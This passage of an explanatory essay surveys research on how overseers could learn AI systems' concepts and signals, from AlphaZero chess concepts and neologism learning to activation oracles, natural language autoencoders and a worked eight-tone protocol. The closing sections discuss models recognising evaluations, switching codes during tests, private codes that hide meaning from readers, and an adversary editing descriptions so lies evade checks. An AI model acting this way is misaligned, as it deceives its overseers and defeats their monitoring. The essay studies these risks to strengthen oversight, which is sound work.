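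The figure of −0.6 for AI pairs is weak evidence about AI in general, because these were simple rule-based programs and 82 per cent of their plays carried no risk, so the gap on those plays had to be zero. Fukushima and colleagues also tested a series of agents trained by Off-Belief Learning. The first interprets past actions almost entirely by their literal content, and each later agent interprets them as if its predecessor had chosen them. When these agents played with copies of themselves, the gap rose from 1.6 points for the first to 21.7 for the fifth. Machines can therefore develop strong conventions, but these games don't test whether a person could follow them.

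A common language doesn't guarantee that a person and a machine will develop conventions together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), students described abstract figures to a partner, either another student or OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told which. Both kinds of partner had the same instructions in English. Pairs of students formed conventions, as did pairs of GPT-5 copies, but mixed pairs didn't. The experiment used a 2025 model with its reasoning effort set to low, so newer systems may adapt better. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), people had even more in common with their partner, because they learned 15 words of an invented language before using it with another person or a language model. Such a study can show how a language changes in use, but not whether people can learn one that only the machine knows.

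### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It may therefore have useful concepts that human players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts inside the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

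They represent a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each chess position. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers take the continuation it prefers and a worse one that it rejected, then look for a vector **v** that satisfies

**v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup>

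at every step *t*. Here **z**<sup>+</sup> is the activity for the preferred continuation, **z**<sup>−</sup> is the activity for the rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, the method looks for one whose entries have the smallest total size, which favours vectors that are mostly zeros.

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of only three numbers. The preferred continuation gives (4, 2, 1) and then (5, 6, 1) over two steps, while the rejected one gives (5, 1, 1) and then (6, 2, 1). The vector (0, 1, 0) satisfies the conditions because the second number is higher in the preferred continuation at both steps. The layers Schut and colleagues used have 16,384 numbers, and they compared the preferred continuation with several rejected ones to rule out accidental matches. For plans that work by preventing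 something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or represented familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they tested whether another program could learn each concept. They collected positions in which its vector satisfied the same conditions, and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. The student improved more with the concept positions, even when tested on random positions. Requiring such low initial agreement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

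The second filter was for novelty. The researchers compared how well they could reconstruct each vector from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games and on human games. They kept only the vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved chess puzzles based on the concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

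| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Results got better for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error works out to at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

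The study also had no human control group. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, but with only about four puzzles per concept in each phase, differences in difficulty could still have affected the results. The grandmasters might also have learned only that surprising moves were often correct. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players already look for unusual moves. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, like the control used for the student network, would have helped to settle the question.

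The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, using the rules, notation and chess theory they already knew, but the researchers had used the network's internal activity to choose which positions to show them. An overseer who could only watch AlphaZero play would have had to find the relevant positions among all its games and guess which ones showed the same concept.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters could have said about the concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn move, then retreats the bishop. The pawn move weakens the enemy king's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards. He could explain the individual moves well, but it is harder to say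 what the two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly in terms of better-placed pieces and the opponent's weaknesses, and warn that this may not capture all of it.

### Coining words for machine concepts

In the AlphaZero study, Schut, Kim and colleagues avoided the need for new words by using examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words to discuss machine concepts. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose creating neologisms, some to give machine concepts names that people can use and others to teach machines human concepts.

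Some researchers argue that familiar words encourage people to see their own concepts in a machine. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest calling its concept *sentiment*<sub>M</sub>, with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. The principle of charity encourages a habit of assuming that others share our concepts, and the new name would counteract it.

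They also argue that the words that survive in a language have a useful level of generality. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and the word *thing* conveys almost no information. A successful word for a machine concept would similarly leave out most details of the network's calculations but still help people predict what the network does.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any new concept in a sentence or a paragraph of existing words, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine. For example, English speakers can form *houseboat* only because they have the word *house*. This argument shows that new words are convenient but doesn't show that they are necessary. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that having a name for a concept is different from understanding it. An overseer could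 use *sentiment*<sub>M</sub> correctly as a label for one unit in a network and still not know when the unit will respond.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method on Google's small Gemma 3 model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word to the model and adjust only that word's embedding. The training prompts end with a request containing the new word, such as "Give me a ~short answer", and the model learns to give short replies like those in the training examples.

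The researchers then ask the model what the new word means. To check the description, they substitute it for the word in a prompt and measure whether the model behaves the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how far the word, a long description and the model's first synonym each moved the model's behaviour from normal (0 per cent) towards the training examples (100 per cent).

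| What the word stands for | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions often worked nearly as well as the new word. But a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced them by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. For the word that made Gemma say "like" more often, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the summary was based on how Gemma wrote its answers, not on anything Gemma said about the word.

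Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, not whether a person can understand it. After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma listed *lack* as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the synonym had seemed to be a mistake. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer who took *lack* in its ordinary sense would misunderstand the concept, even though the description containing it had passed the test.

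These experiments mostly taught human concepts to a machine, whereas an overseer needs to learn the machine's concepts. One experiment came closer to this by using a word for replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such replies 67 per cent of the time when the prompt used the word, compared with 28 per cent when it contained five examples instead. The word therefore captured something about the stronger model's probabilities, but the experiment didn't test whether it helped a person recognise these replies.

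*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method with another small model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers moved the model 95.5 per cent of the way to the examples, and one for answers suited to children moved it 69.2 per cent of the way. Ordinary English instructions moved it 94.8 and 85.7 per cent of the way, so the new words had little advantage for concepts that English can already express. When Park and colleagues asked the model to explain its word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes produced other made-up words, such as *poornessily*. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself.

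*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers' own summary of this work, says they haven't yet established when a model can describe a word it has learned in this way. It also raises the question of whether this works less well for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

### Using a concept and stating it

The grandmasters improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, but nobody scored their ability to describe its concepts. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) measured both performance and description in 1,155 people. Participants moved between points in a network, and each link they followed added to or subtracted from their score. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. People usually avoid such losses, but a learning program found the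 strategy after a few minutes of training.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. Members of later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They had the same rules and scoring system as the machines, but received no explanation of the strategy and had no access to the programs' internals.

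In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, some people in every later generation used the strategy, even though only the first of those generations could learn directly from a machine. It died out in the other six. The populations without machines serve as a control group, which makes the evidence that people learned from the machine much stronger than in the chess study.

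The researchers also asked participants to write down how they had approached the task. In each generation of the mixed populations, between 30 and 50 per cent of people described accepting losses, while almost nobody in the other populations did. These figures include people who never learned the strategy, so they don't show how many of the people who used it could also describe it. The participants didn't see each other's descriptions, so the strategy spread by demonstration alone.

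| Study | Shared beforehand | Evidence that people could use the concept | Evidence that people could state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okumura and colleagues | Three labels and the object under discussion | Their labels partly reflected features that only the agent received | None |
| Fukushima and colleagues | Rules and the literal meaning of hints | They failed less often than the literal content predicted | None |
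| Schut and colleagues | Rules, notation and theory of chess | Correct answers rose from 25% to 47% | Comments on individual puzzles |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Rules and scores | Nine of 15 populations kept the strategy | 30–50% described it |
| Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues | English | None, because the learner was a model | The model's own descriptions, tested on models |

The participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment could probably state what they had learned because English already had the words for it. "Take losses early" is a new idea about the task that uses familiar categories. AlphaZero's concepts seem harder to put into words, and even the researchers who extracted them could describe them only roughly. None of these studies measured both abilities for a concept that people had no words for, the case that matters most to an overseer.

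An overseer who can use a concept but not state it may still predict what a system will do in similar situations. But a colleague would also have to learn the concept from examples, and would have no written definition to check against new cases. If an overseer can state a concept but not use it, the description may be like *lack*, which works on the machine but misleads the person reading it.

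## How an overseer could run such a protocol and check the result

No published study has had an overseer learn the unknown signals of a frontier model (one of the most capable available), test the mapping on new tasks and with a third party, and then trace it to features inside the model. But researchers have tried most of these steps separately, so we can work out what a complete design would involve.

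*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) came closest. Two language models from different providers played a game. The sender saw an object, a string of four arbitrary letters, and described it in twelve symbols from an alphabet of two. The receiver had to pick the object out of eight, and both models then learned only whether the pick was right. A separate program for each model read the scored rounds and rewrote that model's prompt, while the model itself stayed the same.

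In successful runs, the models developed a code with a block of three symbols for each letter, and it also worked for objects they hadn't played with. The code was in the prompts as plain text, where a person could read it. In a harder game, the messages were too short for separate blocks. The basic setup performed near chance in that game, and only some runs succeeded even after Anand and colleagues improved it. An overseer would face a different problem, because in these experiments the two models adapted to each other, no person had to learn the code, and nobody looked for it inside the models.

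### A design for eight signals

Suppose the robot waiter and a machine behind the bar developed a code of eight tones while working together. The robot's settings no longer change, and an overseer now takes the machine's place. The robot takes an order at a table and plays a tone. The overseer, who can't hear the customers, has to pour the right drink.

The bar sells eight drinks, and the overseer assumes for now that each tone stands for a different one. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair the tones with the drinks. If all are equally likely, finding the right one takes log<sub>2</sub> 40,320, or about 15.3, bits of information. Learning only "right" or "wrong" after each pour gives at most one bit, so the overseer would need at least 16 pours.

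The overseer can also learn by changing the menu, without pouring anything. The bar normally offers all eight drinks, but at certain times it uses one of four shorter menus, and the robot and the customers know which menu is in use.

| Drink | Breakfast | Garden | Concert | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tea | yes | yes | – | – |
| Juice | yes | – | yes | – |
| Beer | – | yes | yes | – |
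| Milk | yes | – | – | yes |
| Cider | – | yes | – | yes |
| Wine | – | – | yes | yes |
| Whisky | – | – | – | – |

No two drinks appear on the same set of menus, so swapping any two changes at least one menu, and only one translation fits all the menus. With only the breakfast and garden menus, the drinks would fall into four interchangeable pairs, such as coffee and tea, and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 translations would fit.

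The overseer records which tones the robot plays under each menu. A tone played at breakfast can't mean beer, cider, wine or whisky. A tone played under all four menus must mean coffee. A tone played only at breakfast and in the garden could mean coffee or tea, but another tone already means coffee, so it must mean tea. Once the robot has played each tone under every menu that includes its drink, only a single one-to-one translation is left.

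If customers are equally likely to choose any of the four drinks on each short menu, then with 30 orders per menu, or 120 in total, the chance that some tone is never heard with a menu where it should be is only about 0.3 per cent. That total is in the range that Chocron and Schorlemmer's agents needed for eight words. If an observation is missing, several translations remain possible, including the right one.

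The first three menus would be enough to tell the drinks apart. The fourth helps catch tones that don't stand for a single drink. Every drink is on an even number of the short menus, so if a tone has turned up on only one or three of them after enough orders, it can't mean a single drink. For example, a tone for anything alcoholic would turn up on the garden, concert and late-night menus. Without the late-night menu, it would look the same as the tone for beer. The check doesn't catch everything, since a tone for any hot drink would turn up on all four menus and look like the tone for coffee.

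Kondylidis and colleagues set out further rules for tasks where one party may be a person. Neither party should be able to do the task alone, and their interests shouldn't conflict. In this protocol, the overseer shouldn't be able to guess the order from the customers' habits, as a waiter can when nearly everyone wants beer.

The design also assumes that the robot uses its tones consistently. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), an experiment on codes between language-model agents, the sender's prompt told it to reuse the same code for the same type of object. An overseer usually can't assume that a trained system has followed such a rule.

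An overseer who could hear the orders would need only one order for each drink. The menus are for cases where the overseer can control a task's conditions but can't see what the system is responding to.

### Testing the mapping on new tasks

The overseer now writes down the mapping and stops changing it. To test it, the overseer uses it to pour drinks under conditions held back from the learning stage, and the customers report whether they got what they ordered. If a wrong mapping has an even chance of passing each task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of passing ten tasks is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024.

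This figure applies only to a mapping chosen before the test. If each of the 40,319 wrong mappings had an even chance of passing each task, about 39 of them would pass ten tasks by luck. An overseer who searched for a mapping that fitted the results after seeing them could easily pick one of these. The overseer would need 26 tasks to bring the expected number of wrong mappings that pass by luck below 0.001.

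Errors in a nearly correct mapping are also harder to catch. If the overseer has swapped only beer and wine, and all eight drinks are equally popular, three orders in four will still come out right. The mapping will then pass a test of ten single orders 5.6 per cent of the time, and the overseer needs 25 orders to bring that chance below 1 in 1,024.

A wrong mapping that respects a symmetry of the tasks passes every time, so a longer test doesn't help. If the overseer had used only the breakfast and garden menus, and checked only that each drink was on the menu, a mapping that swapped coffee and tea would always have passed. The customers' reports break this symmetry, but other symmetries may remain. For example, if the beer always comes from the left tap, a tone that means "left tap" produces the same results as one that means "beer" until someone swaps the barrels.

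The held-back tasks should therefore vary things that stayed constant during learning, such as the taps, the glasses and the staff. Anand and colleagues ran a narrower test, using new objects that were new arrangements of familiar letters. It showed that the code extended to new combinations, but not that it would still work if circumstances changed. An overseer has to think of the left tap before testing for it, and cannot calculate the probability of having overlooked something similar.

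### Adding a third party

So far, the robot only sends tones and the overseer only reads them. If the overseer starts playing tones to tell the robot which drink has run out, the same mapping may not work, because the robot may use one code to send tones and another to read them. The overseer might learn both codes without noticing, as the mirrored pairs of agents did.

A colleague who has only the overseer's written table can test for this. The colleague works with the robot and then with the overseer, sending and reading tones with each. If the table describes only one direction, the colleague will fail in the other. The test also shows whether the overseer can state the mapping or has only learned to use it.

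For larger groups, Kondylidis and colleagues suggest a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents who have succeeded with each other in every situation. A newcomer who succeeds with any one of them in both roles necessarily shares their code. Three parties can test every situation when there are only eight drinks, but they cannot test everything that a general-purpose AI system might have to signal.

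The third party should also be unlikely to make the same mistake. A human colleague might mistake "left tap" for "beer", as the overseer did. A second AI system might share quirks with the first. Hewitt and colleagues found two models that both treated *lack* as a word for "brief", and these models would have agreed if they had tested each other's understanding of the word.

### From signals to internal features

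With a correct mapping, the overseer knows which tone the robot plays for beer. The mapping doesn't show whether the robot has a separate internal feature for beer, or where that feature is. To find out, the overseer has to look inside the network.

An overseer could record the network's activity during many orders and subtract the average for beer from the average for wine. This gives a direction in the network's activity that may represent the difference between the two drinks. The overseer then shifts the activity in this direction while the robot is handling an order for beer. If the direction represents the difference, the robot should play the tone for wine. There are 8 × 7 = 56 such changes to predict. If each one made the robot play one of the other tones at random, about eight predictions would be correct by chance.

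The overseer also has to check behaviour other than the tone. If the robot now fetches a wine glass and charges the price of wine, the change has probably affected the category that guides its behaviour. If only the tone changes, the overseer has found a feature that controls the tone. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, since any large disturbance might make the robot behave differently.

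*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as the best available standard for such tests. Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The test was separate from the explanation, so it could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

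Šekrst and Geld also point out that the analysis took a lot of human work for each prompt, and that the features belonged to a second network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original. The answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, which reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it.

At this stage, the overseer goes beyond interaction and changes the network's internal numbers, whereas the waiter in the Italian bar could not directly replace a customer's wish for beer with a wish for wine. The overseer needs permission to read and change these numbers, which outside users of commercial models usually don't have. Changing them may also put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so its reaction might reveal little about how it usually works. Interaction still provides a prediction, made in advance and in human terms, of what each change should do,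 which the internal numbers alone don't provide.

### Asking the model in ordinary language

If the robot runs on a language model, the overseer can ask it what the tones mean. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing such conversations into a method. In "agentic interpretability", the model estimates what the user knows and proactively helps the user understand the model over several turns. The paper's example is an imagined language-model version of AlphaZero that introduces a new chess concept, sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answers questions.

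The method depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that the method may miss important behaviour, and that direct inspection may be better where the stakes are high or the model may be deceptive. The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the procedure. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly criticises the interpretation for depending on the path of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for other people to check.

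They also suggest talking to a model while changing its internals, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see. Nobody seems to have tested how hard that would be for a capable model.

The overseer may do best to treat the robot's answer as a hypothesis. Asking takes a minute and could replace the 120 orders of the learning stage. It also fixes the mapping before the test, as the calculation requires. The overseer would then need only the 25 test orders to catch even a single swap, provided the robot doesn't behave differently during tests.

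### Tools that describe internal activity

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. This took 10 hours of processor time on high-end AI chips for a small model and 90 hours for one with 70 billion parameters. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that the other model would hint at but never say. It succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

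An oracle's answer normally doesn't show how certain the oracle is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is not good evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activity from whether the oracle can put it into words.

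Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words, without the overseer having to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them on several of Anthropic's models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions suggested explanations the researchers hadn't thought to ask about. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

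The descriptions also contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other methods. In one method, they edit a description, convert both versions back into internal activity, and add the difference to the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the model's rhyme changed to match about half the time.

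In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common than a random change did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added activity may simply work like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that this activity influences the answer but doesn't settle whether to call it a belief. The same doubt would apply to a feature that changed the robot's order from beer to wine.

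The autoencoder's training score is a weaker check, since it measures only how well the second model can rebuild the activity from the description. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reversed specific claims, one at a time, in the descriptions from a publicly available autoencoder. Only about 2 per cent of the reversals detectably changed the reconstruction, although the test probably missed some claims that mattered.

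Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two halves developed private codes, in which false wording helped the second half rebuild the activity. Dingeto exposed these codes by pairing the first half with a second half it hadn't trained with. As in the colleague's test, the new half could rely only on the public meaning of the words. The share of coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

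Private codes may be less of a problem in larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. An overseer should still run the test, because training doesn't rule such codes out.

Denamganaï recommends judging a description against equally specific alternatives. In the bar, this means comparing "beer" with "left tap", since nearly any method can tell that a feature for beer isn't about chess. Denamganaï also points out that reading the model's activity as well as the transcript can help only on questions the transcript leaves open, so a test of a tool that reads this activity should include such questions.

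| Method | What the overseer needs | Approximate cost | Errors that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A shared language | Minutes | Answers that don't match what happens inside |
| Activation oracle | Access to internal activity | 10–90 processor-hours of training | Confident wrong answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Access to internal activity | About 580 processor-hours for a model with 27 billion parameters | False details in a plausible description |
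| Protocol with eight tones | Control over the conditions of a task | About 145 orders | Readings that no task separates |
| Changing features | Permission to alter the network | Much expert work for each case | A feature for the signal taken for the category |

The protocol is quick for eight signals but slow for many. With a thousand signals, the overseer would need at least ten menus and, by the same standard as before, about 70,000 orders. At a minute each, the orders would take around 1,200 hours. Anand and colleagues' models avoided this problem because their code was built from reusable parts. A receiver that had learned the blocks for eight letters in four positions could decode messages about all 4,096 objects. An overseer could save time in the same way only if the system's signals were also built from reusable parts.

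The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe each piece of activity, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every step of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. It may therefore make sense to use the descriptions to find promising categories and run the slower tests only on the few that matter most.

### When the partner's interests differ

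The design assumes that the robot does better when the overseer understands it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when this is only partly true. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the true value lies.

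Suppose a customer wants some amount of beer between 0 and 1 litre, with every amount equally likely. The robot knows the amount, *t*, and the overseer wants to pour exactly that. The robot was rewarded for sales in training, so it prefers that the overseer pour *t* + *b*, where *b* is 0.05 litres. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount poured and the amount it prefers. Exact reports can't last, because if the overseer believed them, the robot would gain by adding 0.05 litres to each one.

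Rough reports can last. When the overseer knows only the range, the best amount to pour is its midpoint. At the boundary between two ranges, the robot must have no reason to prefer either message, so the amount it prefers there must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that

length of a range = length of the range below it + 4*b*.

Here 4*b* is 0.2 litres. If there are three ranges and the shortest has length *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 0.2) + (*x* + 0.4) = 1, which gives *x* = 0.133.

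| The customer wants | The overseer pours |
|---|---|
| 0–133 ml | 67 ml |
| 133–467 ml | 300 ml |
| 467–1,000 ml | 733 ml |

At 467 ml, for example, the robot wants the overseer to pour 517 ml, which is halfway between 300 and 733. Four ranges are impossible because they would need more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 litres. If *b* were 0.25 litres or more, even two ranges wouldn't fit, and the robot's messages would carry no information.

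Even if the robot has eight tones, they can convey at most three levels in this equilibrium. An overseer who knew exactly what each tone meant would still not know whether the robot can measure only three levels or is withholding what it knows. Examining the robot's internal activity might answer that question, but more orders wouldn't as long as the conflict of interest remained.

The result assumes that both sides reason perfectly and know how far their interests differ. Language models don't fit this description exactly, but conflicting interests also affect how well they cooperate. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that pairs of cooperative agents who could talk in ordinary language cooperated at least 98 per cent of the time in one-off games. When one agent was selfish, the rate fell to between 27 and 51 per cent in three of the four games. When the agents could send only numerical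 signals, they chose them according to each game's payoffs instead of using a fixed code. A mapping learned in one of these games might therefore fail in another.

A partner with something to hide could also use one code during tests and another the rest of the time. The figure of 1 in 1,024 would then be invalid, because it assumes that a wrong mapping is as likely to fail in a test as outside one. Current models sometimes recognise evaluations, so their behaviour in the protocol may not be typical. The overseer can mix test orders with ordinary ones, but also needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the system chooses to signal.

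Dingeto tried one source of such evidence on a small language model with 160 million parameters. An adversary edited descriptions of the model's activity so that they contained lies but still scored well on reconstruction, and it avoided about 87 per cent of the penalty for lying. A simple decoder that read the activity directly still ranked true claims above false ones 95 per cent of the time. This worked only because Dingeto had trained the model to keep certain facts easy to read. Without that training, the rate fell to 51 per cent, no better than guessing. The adversary could alter only the text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model could disguise its own activity. Dingeto also had to choose the facts in advance, so the method can protect only categories that the overseer can already name.
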